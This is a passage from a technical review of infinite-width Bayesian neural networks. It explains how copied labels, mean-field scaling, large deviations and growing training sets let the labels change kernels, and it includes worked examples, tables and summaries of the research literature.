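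$$K^{(\ell)}=K^{(0)}\Big(\big(K^{(0)}\big)^{-1}yy^{\top}\Big)^{\ell/(L+1)}.$$

In the one-input example, the posterior standard deviation of $g$ at width $N$ is about $\sqrt{3/N}$, which is 0.17 with 100 units and 0.055 with 1,000. The prior is about as narrow but is centred on 1. In the limit, both distributions are point masses, but the location of the posterior depends on the label. A label of 2, for example, would have put it at 2.

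With one input, the labels can only rescale the kernel, but with two they can also change how similar the inputs' representations are. The earlier example had two inputs with a similarity of 0.8. In a network with one linear hidden layer, a noise variance of 0.25 and as many outputs as hidden units, labels of 1 and $-1$ bring the kernel to 0.50 for each input with itself and 0.06 for the pair, so their cosine similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.12. If both labels are 1, it rises to 0.86. Without copying, labels of 1 and $-1$ barely moved the similarity in a layer of 100 units.

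Transfer between tasks also becomes possible again. Suppose this hidden layer has learned from the labels 1 and $-1$, and a second task that shares it has a single noiseless label of 1 on the first input. The second task's prediction for the second input is then 0.12, instead of 0.8 under the fixed kernel.

Yang and colleagues also show that, in a deep Gaussian process, the posterior over each unit's activities is exactly Gaussian, with the learned kernel as its covariance, if there is a unique best set of kernels. They prove uniqueness for linear models, and their nonlinear experiments reached the same solution from very different starting points. Ordinary Bayesian networks with nonlinear units have non-Gaussian posteriors, so the divergences differ in detail and the calculation needs approximations.

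To check the limit, they sampled the posteriors of finite deep Gaussian processes with Langevin dynamics. On 50 examples from the *yacht* dataset, the kernels of a model with two hidden layers of 1,024 units moved far from their prior values and closely matched the optimised ones. On most of the datasets they tried, the match was good at widths of about 128 and above.

### Deep kernel machines

A deep kernel machine discards the weights and optimises the kernels directly, which is possible because each layer has a single learned kernel in this limit. A naive version takes time proportional to $P^3$, so Yang and colleagues learn kernels only for a small set of representative points (inducing points) and use those to compute the entries for all other inputs. Computation time then grows linearly with the number of training examples.

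*Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* extended the method to images in 2023, with a training time of about 77 GPU hours. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) then raised the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 94.5 per cent, a record for kernel methods. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The two neural networks in the table have the same architecture as the 2024 machine and about as many parameters.

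| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed kernel (2023) | 91.2 | – |
| Deep kernel machine (2023) | 92.69 | 72.05 |
| Deep kernel machine (2024) | 94.52 | 75.31 |
| Neural network, Adam optimiser | 94.55 | 74.13 |
| Neural network, stochastic gradient descent | 95.36 | 79.42 |

The 2024 machine makes almost 40 per cent fewer errors on CIFAR-10 than the best fixed kernel. It performs as well as the network trained with Adam but worse than the one trained with stochastic gradient descent, and it takes about six times as long as the Adam network for each pass through the data. Milsom and colleagues conclude that representation learning is increasingly likely to be the main reason why fixed kernels perform worse than neural networks.

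That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the kernels, because the fixed kernel came from a different architecture. The deep kernel machine also learns its inducing inputs and a set of linear maps that combine inducing points between layers. Through these, the labels would affect its predictions even if each layer's kernel followed the standard recursion. A cleaner test would be to train the same machine with its kernels tied to that recursion, as Yang and colleagues did on the small regression datasets.

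Much of the 2024 version's improvement comes from adding noise during training. Milsom and colleagues had found that point-mass kernels overfit, so they replace each learned kernel with a random draw from a Wishart distribution whose mean is that kernel. Without the noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.7 per cent. They turn the noise off for testing, so it works like dropout, which randomly disables units during training, and does not express uncertainty about the kernel. Still, the gain suggests that the lack of spread in a point-mass kernel reduces accuracy even when the labels determine the kernel's value.

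### Rare outputs and the kernels behind them

Papagiannouli and colleagues obtain a label-dependent kernel without adding outputs. They take a network with standard scaling and divide its output $f$ by a further $\sqrt N$, giving $H=f/\sqrt N$. Under the prior, $f$ is of order one and $H$ is close to zero, so a value such as $H=3$ is a rare event. The rescaled output therefore has a rate function $I(h)$, as kernels do.

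A network can produce a large output in two ways. It can draw unusual output weights on top of a typical kernel, or it can draw an unusual kernel that makes large outputs easier. The most probable route combines them, so the rate function contains a minimum over kernels:

$$I(h)=\min_{K}\Big\{\tfrac12\,h^{\top}K^{-1}h+I(K)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the cost of the output given the kernel, and $I(K)$ is the cost of the kernel itself. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel has only the first term, evaluated at $K_\infty$. In the one-input linear example, $I(g)=\tfrac12(g-1-\log g)$, and the fixed kernel gives $H=3$ a rate of 4.5. If the kernel can change, the best choice is

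$$g=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4h^2}}{2}=3.54,$$

and the rate falls to 1.91. Outputs of this size are still rare, but they have a probability of roughly $e^{-1.9N}$ in the network and only $e^{-4.5N}$ in the Gaussian process. Nearly all the networks that produce them have a kernel near 3.54. The Gaussian process limit describes typical draws correctly and misses these exceptions.

Training labels can turn the exceptions into the typical case, if the likelihood is sharp enough. Papagiannouli and colleagues use a likelihood proportional to $e^{-N\mathcal L(H)}$, where $\mathcal L(H)$ is half the sum of squared errors. The posterior then concentrates on the predictor and kernel that jointly minimise the rate plus the loss. Minimising over the predictor leaves an objective for the kernel alone:

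$$I(K)+\tfrac12\,y^{\top}(K+I)^{-1}y,$$

where the $I$ inside the brackets is the identity matrix. In the one-input example, a label of 3 moves the kernel from 1 to 2.76.

They prove that the selected kernel differs from $K_\infty$ whenever the training labels are not all zero. When the rate function is smooth, this is because it has its minimum at $K_\infty$, so a small change in the kernel barely increases it. The fit term has a nonzero slope there unless $y=0$, so a small change in the right direction lowers the fit term by more than it raises the rate function. The result holds for deep fully connected networks whose activation functions have bounded slope. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* also derives a large deviation principle for a posterior.

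In their numerical examples, Papagiannouli and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer and six training points from a step function. With ReLU units, the selected kernel differed from $K_\infty$ at every output value they considered. They also checked the prior by drawing ten million random networks at each of four widths up to 256. As the width grew, the frequencies of rare outputs approached the predicted rates.

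Their posterior simulation is weaker evidence for kernel selection. At width 128 and a test input of 5, the sharpened posterior had a mean of 1.936 and a standard deviation of 0.187, compared with 1.879 and 1.977 under standard scaling. Sharpening the likelihood in the same way for a fixed-kernel Gaussian process would divide its standard deviation by $\sqrt{128}$, giving 0.175. Almost all the narrowing therefore comes from the likelihood rather than the kernel. The step function equals 1 at this input, so both predictions were much too high. The simulation shows that the posterior concentrates as predicted, but it gives no evidence that the selected kernel generalises better.

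### Mean-field scaling

Dividing the output by an extra $\sqrt N$ is also the defining step of mean-field scaling. With output weights $v_j$ of variance 1, a mean-field network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma_0N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j\,h_j(x).$$

The constant $\gamma_0$ controls how strongly the network learns features. For $\gamma_0=1$, this output is the $H$ of the large-deviation calculation, which is the average of $v_jh_j$ over units. For the network to output 3, this average must be 3, although it is close to zero under the prior. Under standard scaling, the average need only be $3/\sqrt N$, which is 0.03 for 10,000 units.

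Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, write the posterior for a two-layer network of width $N$ whose output is divided by $N^\gamma$, where $\gamma=\tfrac12$ is standard scaling and $\gamma=1$ is mean-field scaling. They approximate the effect of the other hidden units on each unit by its average. The term through which the labels affect a unit has size $1/(\kappa^2N^\gamma)$, where $\kappa^2$ is the noise level. Under standard scaling with fixed noise, this term goes to zero as the width grows, so each unit's posterior approaches its prior.

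Mean-field scaling alone would make this worse, because $1/N$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$. If the noise level stays fixed, the prior keeps the output near zero, and in a wide enough network the noise term accounts for the labels. Reducing the noise alone does not help either. The one-input example had no noise, and its kernel still returned to 1 in the standard limit. With a single output, the labels change the kernel only if the output is scaled down and the noise variance falls at least as fast as $1/N$.

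*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* combines the two by multiplying the loss by $\gamma_0^2N$. This gives the same kind of objective as the large-deviation calculation, with a factor of $\gamma_0^2$ on the fit term, so the two accounts describe the same learning, though they begin differently. As $\gamma_0$ goes to zero, the kernel approaches its fixed value. The table compares the kernel of the one-input linear network in several infinite-width limits, without label noise.

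| Limit | Label 0.5 | Label 1 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied labels | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean-field, $\gamma_0=0.3$ | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| Mean-field, $\gamma_0=1$ | 1.21 | 1.62 | 3.54 |

Copied labels can shrink the kernel, but in this example mean-field scaling can only enlarge it. When a network has $N$ outputs that all equal 0.5, they are good evidence that the outputs vary less than under the prior. A mean-field network has one output, with a prior standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$. Any value of order one is much larger than that, so a larger kernel always makes that value more likely.

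The hidden units also change. With a label of 3 and $\gamma_0=1$, the correlation between $h_j$ and $v_j$ across units rises from 0 to 0.85, so units with large positive activity tend to have large positive output weights. In the limit, each unit is still an independent draw, but from a distribution that depends on the label.

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* finds that in deep linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, the overlap between the kernel and the labels grows exponentially from layer to layer. With eight layers and $\gamma_0=4$, the predicted kernels agreed with those of a network of about 1,000 units sampled by Langevin dynamics. In a five-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the kernels aligned with the labels as $\gamma_0$ increased, starting at the last layer. With nonlinear units, the inputs to the nonlinearity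 are no longer Gaussian, so the theory has to be solved numerically.

Kernel-adaptation theories also apply to finite-width networks with standard scaling, but *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* describes them as accurate under mean-field scaling and only partly accurate under standard scaling. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) treats mean-field scaling as one of two main ways to go beyond the Gaussian process. The other is to let the number of examples grow in proportion to the width.

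### What mean-field networks can learn

An infinite network has unlimited units, so one might suspect that its mean-field limit can learn functions that no practical network could. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove otherwise for inputs made of $d$ components that are each $+1$ or $-1$. They measure the complexity of a target function by how improbable it is that a network drawn from the prior fits it:

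$$s(y,\varepsilon)=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\Big(-\frac1N\log\Pr\big(\text{error}\le\varepsilon\big)\Big).$$

This is measured per hidden unit, so it does not depend on the width. Vaintrob and Hänni show that, for networks of fixed depth with bounded activation functions, four conditions on a family of targets are equivalent: $s$ is polynomial in $d$ (at most a fixed power of $d$), the infinite network learns the targets from polynomially many examples, some network of polynomial width and weight size can compute them with small error, and a Bayesian network of polynomial width can learn them from polynomially many examples.

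The proof runs in both directions. Given a small network that computes the target, one can build a wide one by replacing each unit with many slightly noisy copies. The number of distinct units does not grow with the width, so $s$ stays small. Conversely, given an infinite network that fits the target with small $s$, one can build a small network by sampling a polynomial number of its units. The labels strongly affect only a few directions of each unit's activity, so the construction preserves those directions and redraws the rest from the prior. The small network then agrees closely with the infinite one on every input.

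If the target is the product of 50 unknown components out of 100, there are about $10^{29}$ possible products, so by the earlier counting argument a fully connected fixed kernel would need at least $5\times10^{28}$ examples on average to explain half the variance. A small network can compute any such product from the sum of the relevant components, so the mean-field network needs only a polynomial number of examples.

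However, the theorem bounds the number of examples needed, not the computing time. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that any practical training algorithm finds this posterior, and their polynomial bounds get worse rapidly with depth. The loss in their posterior is also multiplied by $N$, as in the other mean-field results.

Sampling experiments suggest how the hidden units find the relevant components. Göring and colleagues used Langevin sampling to train two-layer ReLU networks with 512 units on products of a few components. With few examples, the units stayed close to their prior. Beyond a critical number of examples, a few units abruptly aligned with the target while most remained unspecialised. The corresponding Gaussian process improved only gradually.

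Their simplest theory predicted roughly when the change would occur but underestimated how much accuracy improved afterwards. In the real networks, units that respond to the relevant components reinforce their own weights on those components. Adding a learnable variance for each input component, as in Neal's automatic relevance determination, made the theory match the learning curves. Learnable variances, which can also adjust a fixed kernel, therefore approximate part of what a finite hidden layer learns, at least when the relevant features are individual inputs.

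### The neural tangent kernel of gradient training

Gradient training has its own infinite-width limit, described by the neural tangent kernel:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x').$$

An entry of the tangent kernel measures how much a small gradient step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Yang and colleagues point out that this kernel is better suited to studying how predictions change during training, while the limiting kernel of a Bayesian network is better suited to studying representations.

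In the linear network with one hidden layer, the tangent kernel differs from the hidden-layer kernel. For an input of unit length, the gradients with respect to the output weights contribute the average of $h_j^2$, which is 1 in the wide limit. The gradients with respect to the hidden weights contribute the average of $v_j^2$, which is also 1. The tangent kernel is therefore 2, whereas the hidden-layer kernel is 1. In a deeper network, the tangent kernel sums the contributions of the weights in every layer.

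With standard scaling, the tangent kernel also stays fixed during training, so it doesn't depend on the labels. To move the output from 0 to 3 in a network with 10,000 hidden units, gradient descent changes each weight by about 0.015 on average, while the weights are of order 1. These changes add up in the output but leave the gradients almost the same. The hidden weights help to fit the labels, unlike in the Bayesian limit, where the output weights account for the entire fit.

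The remedy is also similar. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that dividing the output by the width, instead of by its square root, lets the weights move substantially and the representations adapt to the data. This makes each gradient smaller, so the learning rate has to grow with the width.

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* shows that a network trained with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero, becomes a kernel predictor that uses its final tangent kernel. Weight decay gradually removes the influence of the random starting point, so the final output depends only on the learned kernel and the labels. Without weight decay, some of that influence remains. In a network with 5,000 hidden units trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images, the kernel formula matched the predictions with weight decay but not without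 it.

Bayesian and gradient-trained networks can both have kernels that adapt to the labels at infinite width. These kernels generally differ, because the Bayesian kernel is an average over the posterior, while the gradient-trained kernel is the one reached at the end of training.

### Do the scaled posteriors still express beliefs?

One can object that these limits recover representation learning by misstating the evidence. Suppose the modeller has one measurement of each label, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Copying the labels 10,000 times treats the copies as 10,000 separate outputs that happen to agree. Multiplying the squared error by 10,000 is equivalent to assuming a noise standard deviation of 0.005. The posterior follows correctly from these assumptions, but the modeller does not believe them. On this view, someone with Gaussian weight priors and ordinary data should either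 accept the fixed kernel that follows or choose a different prior.

The objection applies more strongly to a sharpened likelihood than to copied labels. When the likelihood sharpens with width, uncertainty about the function shrinks too, as in the drop from 1.977 to 0.187 at width 128. With copied labels, each output keeps its own weights and original noise. Given the learned kernel, each output is an ordinary Gaussian process whose predictive variance does not shrink with the number of copies. Copying therefore makes the model overconfident about the kernel, but not directly about predictions given that kernel.

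Yang and colleagues reply that the limit is a valid probabilistic model with a well-defined prior and posterior. This is correct but does not fully answer the objection, because the model is valid for a dataset with $N$ outputs, and the modeller's dataset has fewer. A better defence is to treat the limit as an approximation to a finite network. A real network has a certain number of hidden units per output, $\nu$, and the standard limit sends this ratio to infinity. The Bayesian representation learning limit can hold it at its actual value. In the one-input example, the objective then gives

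$$\nu g^2-(\nu-1)g-9=0.$$

For a single output and widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, the solutions are 1.500, 1.074 and 1.008. The exact posterior means for these networks, without copied labels, are 1.541, 1.075 and 1.008. Used this way, copying the labels is a calculation method that preserves a finite network's balance between prior and data, and it predicts only a small change when the real change is small.

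This defence does not cover every use of the method. The 2024 deep kernel machine gives its divergence terms a weight of only 0.001. Read literally in the objective above, that weight means a thousand outputs for every hidden unit, far more than the ten classes of CIFAR-10 could justify. Milsom and colleagues chose the settings for accuracy and numerical stability, and every training run failed when they set the weight to zero. The machine is therefore better judged as a predictor than as a statement of belief.

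*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* offers a different defence of sharpened likelihoods, treating the posterior as the long-run distribution of weights under noisy gradient descent with weight decay. The factor of $N$ then describes how the network is trained, so it need not match anyone's beliefs about label noise. This is a reasonable way to study trained networks, and the simulations support it. It is less useful to a modeller who wants reliable error bars, because those would shrink as the network widens even if the data stayed the same.

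## Training sets that grow with the width

Copying the labels and sharpening the likelihood both strengthen the evidence artificially. More real data would also strengthen it, because every training example adds a term to the log-likelihood. The fixed-kernel theorem excludes this effect by assuming that the number of examples $P$ stays constant while the width $N$ goes to infinity. In practice, $P$ is often larger than $N$. For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the fully connected networks that Lee and colleagues trained on it had 2,048 units per layer.

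In the proportional regime, $P$ and $N$ go to infinity with their ratio $\alpha=P/N$, the load, held constant. The log-likelihood then has $P$ terms, while the log-prior over kernels is $-N$ times a divergence, so neither automatically dominates. Stretching the kernel along one direction, meaning one weighting of the training inputs, lowers the log-prior by an amount of order $N$, which $P$ labels can offset. Changing it along all $P$ directions lowers the log-prior by an amount of order $NP$, which is too large for the labels to offset. The labels can therefore change the kernel substantially along a few directions, but not along all of them.

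### Integrating out a linear network

In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) worked out the consequences for deep linear networks. Here the network has $L$ linear hidden layers of $N$ units, with standard scaling, $\sigma_w=1$, one output, no biases and no label noise. Their method removes the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output.

Averaging over the output weights leaves a Gaussian over the outputs, whose covariance is the random kernel $K^{(L)}$ of the top hidden layer. Given the layer below, $K^{(L)}$ is Wishart with mean $K^{(L-1)}$. The distribution of the outputs depends on $K^{(L)}$ only through sums of the form $t^\top K^{(L)}t$, where $t$ is a fixed list of coefficients. For a Wishart matrix, each such sum has the same distribution as

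$$q_L\; t^\top K^{(L-1)}t,$$

where $q_L$ is the average of $N$ squared standard Gaussians. Averaging over the top hidden layer therefore has the same effect on the outputs as replacing $K^{(L)}$ by $q_LK^{(L-1)}$. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives a mixture of Gaussians with covariance $QK^{(0)}$, where $Q=q_1q_2\cdots q_L$. One random number per layer has replaced a random $P\times P$ matrix per layer. Physicists call this kind of procedure renormalization: the variables that have been averaged out survive only as a change in a remaining parameter, here the scale of the kernel.

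The labels then select a value for each $q_\ell$. Up to constants and smaller terms, the log-posterior is $N/2$ times

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\log q_\ell-q_\ell\big)-\alpha\Big(\log Q+\frac{r}{Q}\Big),\qquad r=\frac1P\,y^{\top}\big(K^{(0)}\big)^{-1}y.$$

The number $r$ measures how large the labels are compared with what the limiting prior predicts, and labels drawn from that prior have $r$ close to 1. Both parts of the expression now stay the same size as the network grows, so the posterior concentrates on the maximum. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that every $q_\ell$ has the same value $u$, which satisfies

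$$1-u=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{r}{u^L}\Big).$$

This is the self-consistent equation of Li and Sompolinsky. If the load is zero, $u=1$ and we recover the Gaussian process limit. If $r=1$, then $u=1$ at every load, because the labels are already as large as the limiting prior predicts. The table gives the scale $Q=u^L$ for labels with $r=4$, which are about twice as large as the limiting prior predicts.

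| Load $P/N$ | One hidden layer | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 3.88 |

With one hidden layer, $u$ solves the same quadratic equation as the kernel in the copied-label example, with $N/P$ in place of the number of hidden units per output. A large training set therefore affects the scale in the same way as copying the labels, but the modeller doesn't have to misstate the data.

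The effect is larger if the prior variances are badly chosen. With ten hidden layers whose weights have variance $1/(2N)$ instead of $1/N$, the limiting kernel is 1,024 times smaller than the input kernel. If $P=N$ and $r=1$, where $r$ is still relative to the input kernel, the posterior scale is 0.53 instead of 1/1,024. With a fixed kernel, the modeller would have to make that correction.

Li and Sompolinsky used a standard approximation from statistical physics to derive their equation for the limit of large $N$ and $P$. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (Bassetti and Gherardi, 2024) gave the result a rigorous basis by proving that the prior over outputs is exactly a mixture of Gaussians at any width, including for networks with several outputs or convolutional layers. The paper also derived an analytical formula for the posterior under squared error.

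### Depth, data and width together

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, by Hanin and Zlokapa, gives exact formulas for any depth, width and number of examples up to the input dimension, again with one output and no label noise. It also explains what the single learned number means. A linear network computes $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ for some vector $\theta$. The training labels determine the part of $\theta$ that lies in the span of the training inputs. They don't directly constrain the remaining part, and by symmetry the posterior has no preferred direction for it, so the data can affect only the length of that part.

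The labels don't affect this length either if the network has no hidden layers. With hidden layers, all the components of $\theta$ share the random factors $q_\ell$, so unexpectedly large labels are evidence for a large shared scale. They therefore also make large outputs more probable on inputs unlike any in the training set.

If depth and dataset size are both large but much smaller than the width, the posterior depends on the three sizes only through $\lambda=LP/N$. The scale is then $r/(1+t)$, where $t$ solves

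$$r=(1+t)\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

For $r=4$ this gives a scale of 1.25 at $\lambda=0.1$, 2.2 at $\lambda=1$ and 3.6 at $\lambda=10$. A network of width 10,000 has $\lambda=1$ with either ten layers and 1,000 examples or 50 layers and 200 examples. In this range, doubling the depth changes the scale as much as doubling the dataset does, if $r$ stays the same.

As $\lambda$ grows, the scale approaches $r$, the value that maximises the marginal likelihood. The scale also equals $r$ when depth grows in proportion to width and dataset size. Infinite depth in a linear network therefore has the same effect as tuning the prior. Hanin and Zlokapa find that, with the weight variance fixed at $1/N$ and width proportional to dataset size, the marginal likelihood is highest when depth is proportional to width, and exponentially smaller at any fixed depth. They regard this as a principled Bayesian reason to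 prefer deep networks, at least linear ones. But a shallow network with a tuned weight variance makes the same predictions, so the only advantage of depth in this setting is that the weight variance doesn't need tuning.

### What renormalization does to predictions

With one output and no label noise, rescaling the kernel multiplies the variance but does not change the mean prediction, because the scale cancels in $k_*^\top K^{-1}y$. With label noise, rescaling also changes the mean. In the earlier prediction example, with a similarity of 0.8, a noise variance of 0.25 and a label of 2, doubling the kernel would raise the mean from 1.28 to 1.42 and the variance from 0.488 to 0.862. Halving the noise variance would have the same effect on the mean.

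Li and Sompolinsky measure error by the expected squared error of a single draw from the posterior, which is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance. In the proportional regime without label noise, the width affects only the variance, but this can change the error a good deal. When $\sigma_w=1$, wider networks have a higher error if $r$ is below 1 and a lower error if it is above 1. Averaging the predictions over the posterior gives the same result at every width.

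The change is less trivial with several outputs, because the scale becomes a matrix $Q$ with a row and a column for each output. The covariance between output $a$ at $x$ and output $b$ at $x'$ is then $Q_{ab}K^{(0)}(x,x')$. Suppose two outputs have identical labels with $r=1$ each, in a network with one hidden layer and a load of 0.5. Then $Q$ has 0.89 on the diagonal and 0.39 off it, so the two outputs have a correlation of 0.44 on new inputs. Observing the first output's label on a new input therefore shifts the prediction for the second output by 0.44 times the difference between that label and its predicted value. In Neal's limit, the second prediction would not change. The car, ship and truck outputs on CIFAR-10, described earlier, depend on each other in this way.

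In a convolutional network the labels can also change which parts of two images the kernel compares. For one hidden layer with $S$ positions and no pooling, the renormalized kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\frac1S\sum_{i,j}Q_{ij}\,K_{ij}(x,x'),$$

where $K_{ij}$ compares position $i$ in one image with position $j$ in the other. At infinite width $Q$ is the identity matrix, so the network compares images only at matching positions. This is the loss that Novak and colleagues identified. At finite load, as *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* shows, $Q_{ij}$ moves away from its limiting value where the local kernel for positions $i$ and $j$ overlaps strongly with the labels. The off-diagonal entries bring back comparisons between different positions, and since they change the kernel's shape, they can change the mean prediction even without noise.

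### Effective and empirical kernels

The renormalized kernel is an effective kernel: it describes the outputs after averaging over all the weights. It is not the table of similarities between hidden activities, which is the empirical kernel. Li and Sompolinsky calculate the posterior mean of the empirical kernel too. With one hidden layer it is

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat K\mid y\big]=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)K^{(0)}+\frac{1}{Nu}\,yy^{\top}.$$

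The term $yy^\top$ arises because, for fixed output weights, the noiseless labels determine one weighted sum of the hidden activities on each training input. The activities in the other $N-1$ directions keep their prior. At small loads, $u$ is close to 1, and the formula reduces to the order-$1/N$ correction for a fixed training set.

Suppose 1,000 perpendicular inputs of unit length have labels of 2 or $-2$, half of each, and the hidden layer has 1,000 units. Then $r=4$ and $u=2$. The kernel entry for two inputs with the same label rises by 0.002, about a sixteenth of its prior standard deviation. This shift is too small to detect in a single pair, but the shifts in all the entries follow the same pattern. Together they raise the kernel's value in the direction of the labels, $y^\top\hat Ky/|y|^2$, from 1 to about 3, so the hidden layer has learned to separate the two classes.

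The effective kernel in this example has only doubled, and the similarity between any two different inputs is still zero. The two descriptions give the same outputs. On a new input, the hidden activity in the learned direction is proportional to the network's output, so it contains no information about the input beyond the prediction. If the hidden kernel in an experiment has clear blocks for the classes, the labels have changed the representation, but that change isn't necessarily why the network is accurate on new inputs.

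### Nonlinear networks with one hidden layer

With nonlinear units, the empirical kernel is no longer Wishart, and no exact reduction to a few numbers is known. In *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022), Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues found an approximate reduction for a single hidden layer. The linear argument works because the weighted sum of a unit's activities over the training inputs, $\sum_\mu t_\mu h(x_\mu)$, is Gaussian. For a tanh or ReLU unit it isn't, but when $P$ is large the sum has many terms, and a central limit theorem for functions of correlated Gaussians suggests that it is nearly Gaussian. The nonlinear layer then behaves like a linear one with the limiting kernel $K_\infty$ in place of $K^{(0)}$, so the result for one output is again a single rescaling of the kernel.

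From this, Pacelli and colleagues derived a closed formula for the generalisation error and a link to Student's t processes, which are Gaussian processes with a random overall scale. The Gaussian step has only an informal justification, and it would fail if the coefficients were concentrated on a few inputs. *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) therefore tested where the theory holds by training one-hidden-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Langevin dynamics.

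Li and Sompolinsky had already tried extending their equation for linear networks to deep ReLU networks by inserting the Cho and Saul kernel, reasoning that scaling a ReLU layer's input scales its output by the same factor. They presented this as a heuristic, and it agreed reasonably well with simulations of networks with up to about five hidden layers but failed for deeper ones.

### The Wishart assumption in deep networks

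In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Baglioni, Keup and colleagues extend the approach to deep networks with general activation functions. They assume that the kernel's random variation, after passing through the remaining layers, affects the outputs as if it were Wishart-distributed. The rest of the calculation for linear networks then applies, and a fully connected network with one output has the effective kernel $QK_\infty$. For ReLU units, this reproduces the heuristic theory of Li and Sompolinsky.

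The assumption is exact only for linear networks. For a single input it is clearly wrong for ReLU units, since the kernel entry has a relative variance of $5/N$ per layer instead of $2/N$. Baglioni and colleagues need it only for the combinations of many inputs that dominate the posterior, and they argue that the nonzero average activity of ReLU units has a negligible effect on those. They also checked it by estimating how fast the probability of unusual scales falls in random networks. The estimates closely matched the prediction for error-function units, but unusual scales were more probable than predicted for ReLU networks with three and five layers.

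The main test compared the theory with posterior samples from networks of 200 units per layer. In one set of experiments, networks of error-function units learned to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in MNIST, with various depths and training set sizes and a noise variance of 0.1. The goodness of fit was 0.993 for training error and 0.999 for test error. These figures are not accuracies. They measure how much of the difference between the finite network and the infinite-width prediction the theory explains:

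$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(\text{relative error of the theory})^2}{\sum(\text{relative error of the infinite-width limit})^2}.$$

Because the errors are squared, a value of 0.999 means that the typical remaining error is about 3 per cent as large as that of the infinite-width limit. The lowest value for test error in the main comparisons is 0.914, for ReLU networks on random Gaussian inputs, where the remaining error is about 29 per cent as large. Even there, the theory correctly predicted that finite width would change the test error in opposite directions in shallow and deeper networks, which a first-order correction proportional to depth could not predict.

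The theory breaks down in two ways when both depth and load are large. On Gaussian inputs with a load of 2.5, its predictions gradually worsen beyond about three layers. The second failure is abrupt and occurred in ReLU networks with six or more layers, trained to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10 at the same load and with little noise. The sampler first settled at the errors the theory predicts. Much later, sometimes after millions of updates, training and test error both dropped suddenly and never returned to those values. Four sampling algorithms gave the same result, and the drop became sharper as $N$ and $P$ grew together, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of small networks.

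No one has yet explained this transition. It suggests that deep nonlinear networks can learn something that a rescaled kernel doesn't describe, and that this improves their predictions. It also weakens the other tests slightly, because a sampler that seems to have converged may not have reached a similar drop yet.

For convolutional networks, Baglioni and colleagues find that the labels can reweight whole paths through the layers, from image patches to the output. In networks trained on 500 images to distinguish pullovers from coats, the theory reproduced much of the shift in the mean prediction for individual images. But reducing the number of channels, which strengthens the effect, raised the test error in both architectures they tried. A change in the kernel's shape therefore does not guarantee better predictions, at least with so few images.

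### Lower variance under mean-field scaling

Baglioni and colleagues also applied the theory to mean-field scaling, in which the output is divided by a further $\sqrt N$ and the hidden layers must adapt strongly. They trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers on 1,000 images of cars and planes, lowering the noise variance in proportion to $1/N$. The test error was much lower than under standard scaling, almost entirely because predictions varied less between posterior draws. The error of the mean prediction was about the same.

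At a width of 4,000, the empirical kernel of the last hidden layer had a strong block for each class. The effective kernel was the limiting kernel multiplied by 0.119, and it predicted the test error well. As in the linear example, the representation of this nonlinear network visibly changed, but a rescaled fixed kernel accounted for the predictions. Averaging the outputs of many networks with standard scaling would therefore have recovered most of the gain. The result is for one task with two classes, and Baglioni and colleagues leave open whether the mean prediction would also differ on other tasks.

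### Whether rescaling counts as representation learning

When the training set grows with the width, the network does learn representations by the definition used here. The posterior over the hidden-layer kernels depends on the labels, and the change in the direction of the labels remains large as the network grows. The fixed-kernel theorem therefore doesn't extend to this case.

However, this learning has little practical value for a fully connected network with one output. It affects the outputs in the same way as tuning one constant, which a modeller can do for an ordinary Gaussian process. The effective kernel still ranks the similarities between inputs in the same order. The term "representation learning" fits better with several outputs, where one task's labels affect the predictions for another, and in convolutional networks, where the labels change which parts of the images matter.

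A fully connected network might need far more data to learn more than the scale of its kernel. Each hidden layer above the first has $N^2$ incoming weights, so with $P\approx N$ labels most of them stay close to their prior. Baglioni and colleagues point to recent work on networks trained on the outputs of a random network of the same kind, where the hidden units specialise only when the number of examples grows like $N^2$. For a width of 2,048, that would be about four million examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, which is 24 times the width but only about 1 per cent of its square, so neither the proportional regime nor the quadratic one clearly describes that benchmark.

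## Priors that keep the kernel random

Copying the labels or sharpening the likelihood can move the kernel of an infinite network, but the posterior over the kernel is still a point mass. Another approach changes the prior instead of the likelihood, so that the kernel stays random however wide the network is. Researchers have done this with narrow layers, random draws of the kernel itself, and weights of infinite variance. These priors differ greatly in how much of the kernel the labels can change.

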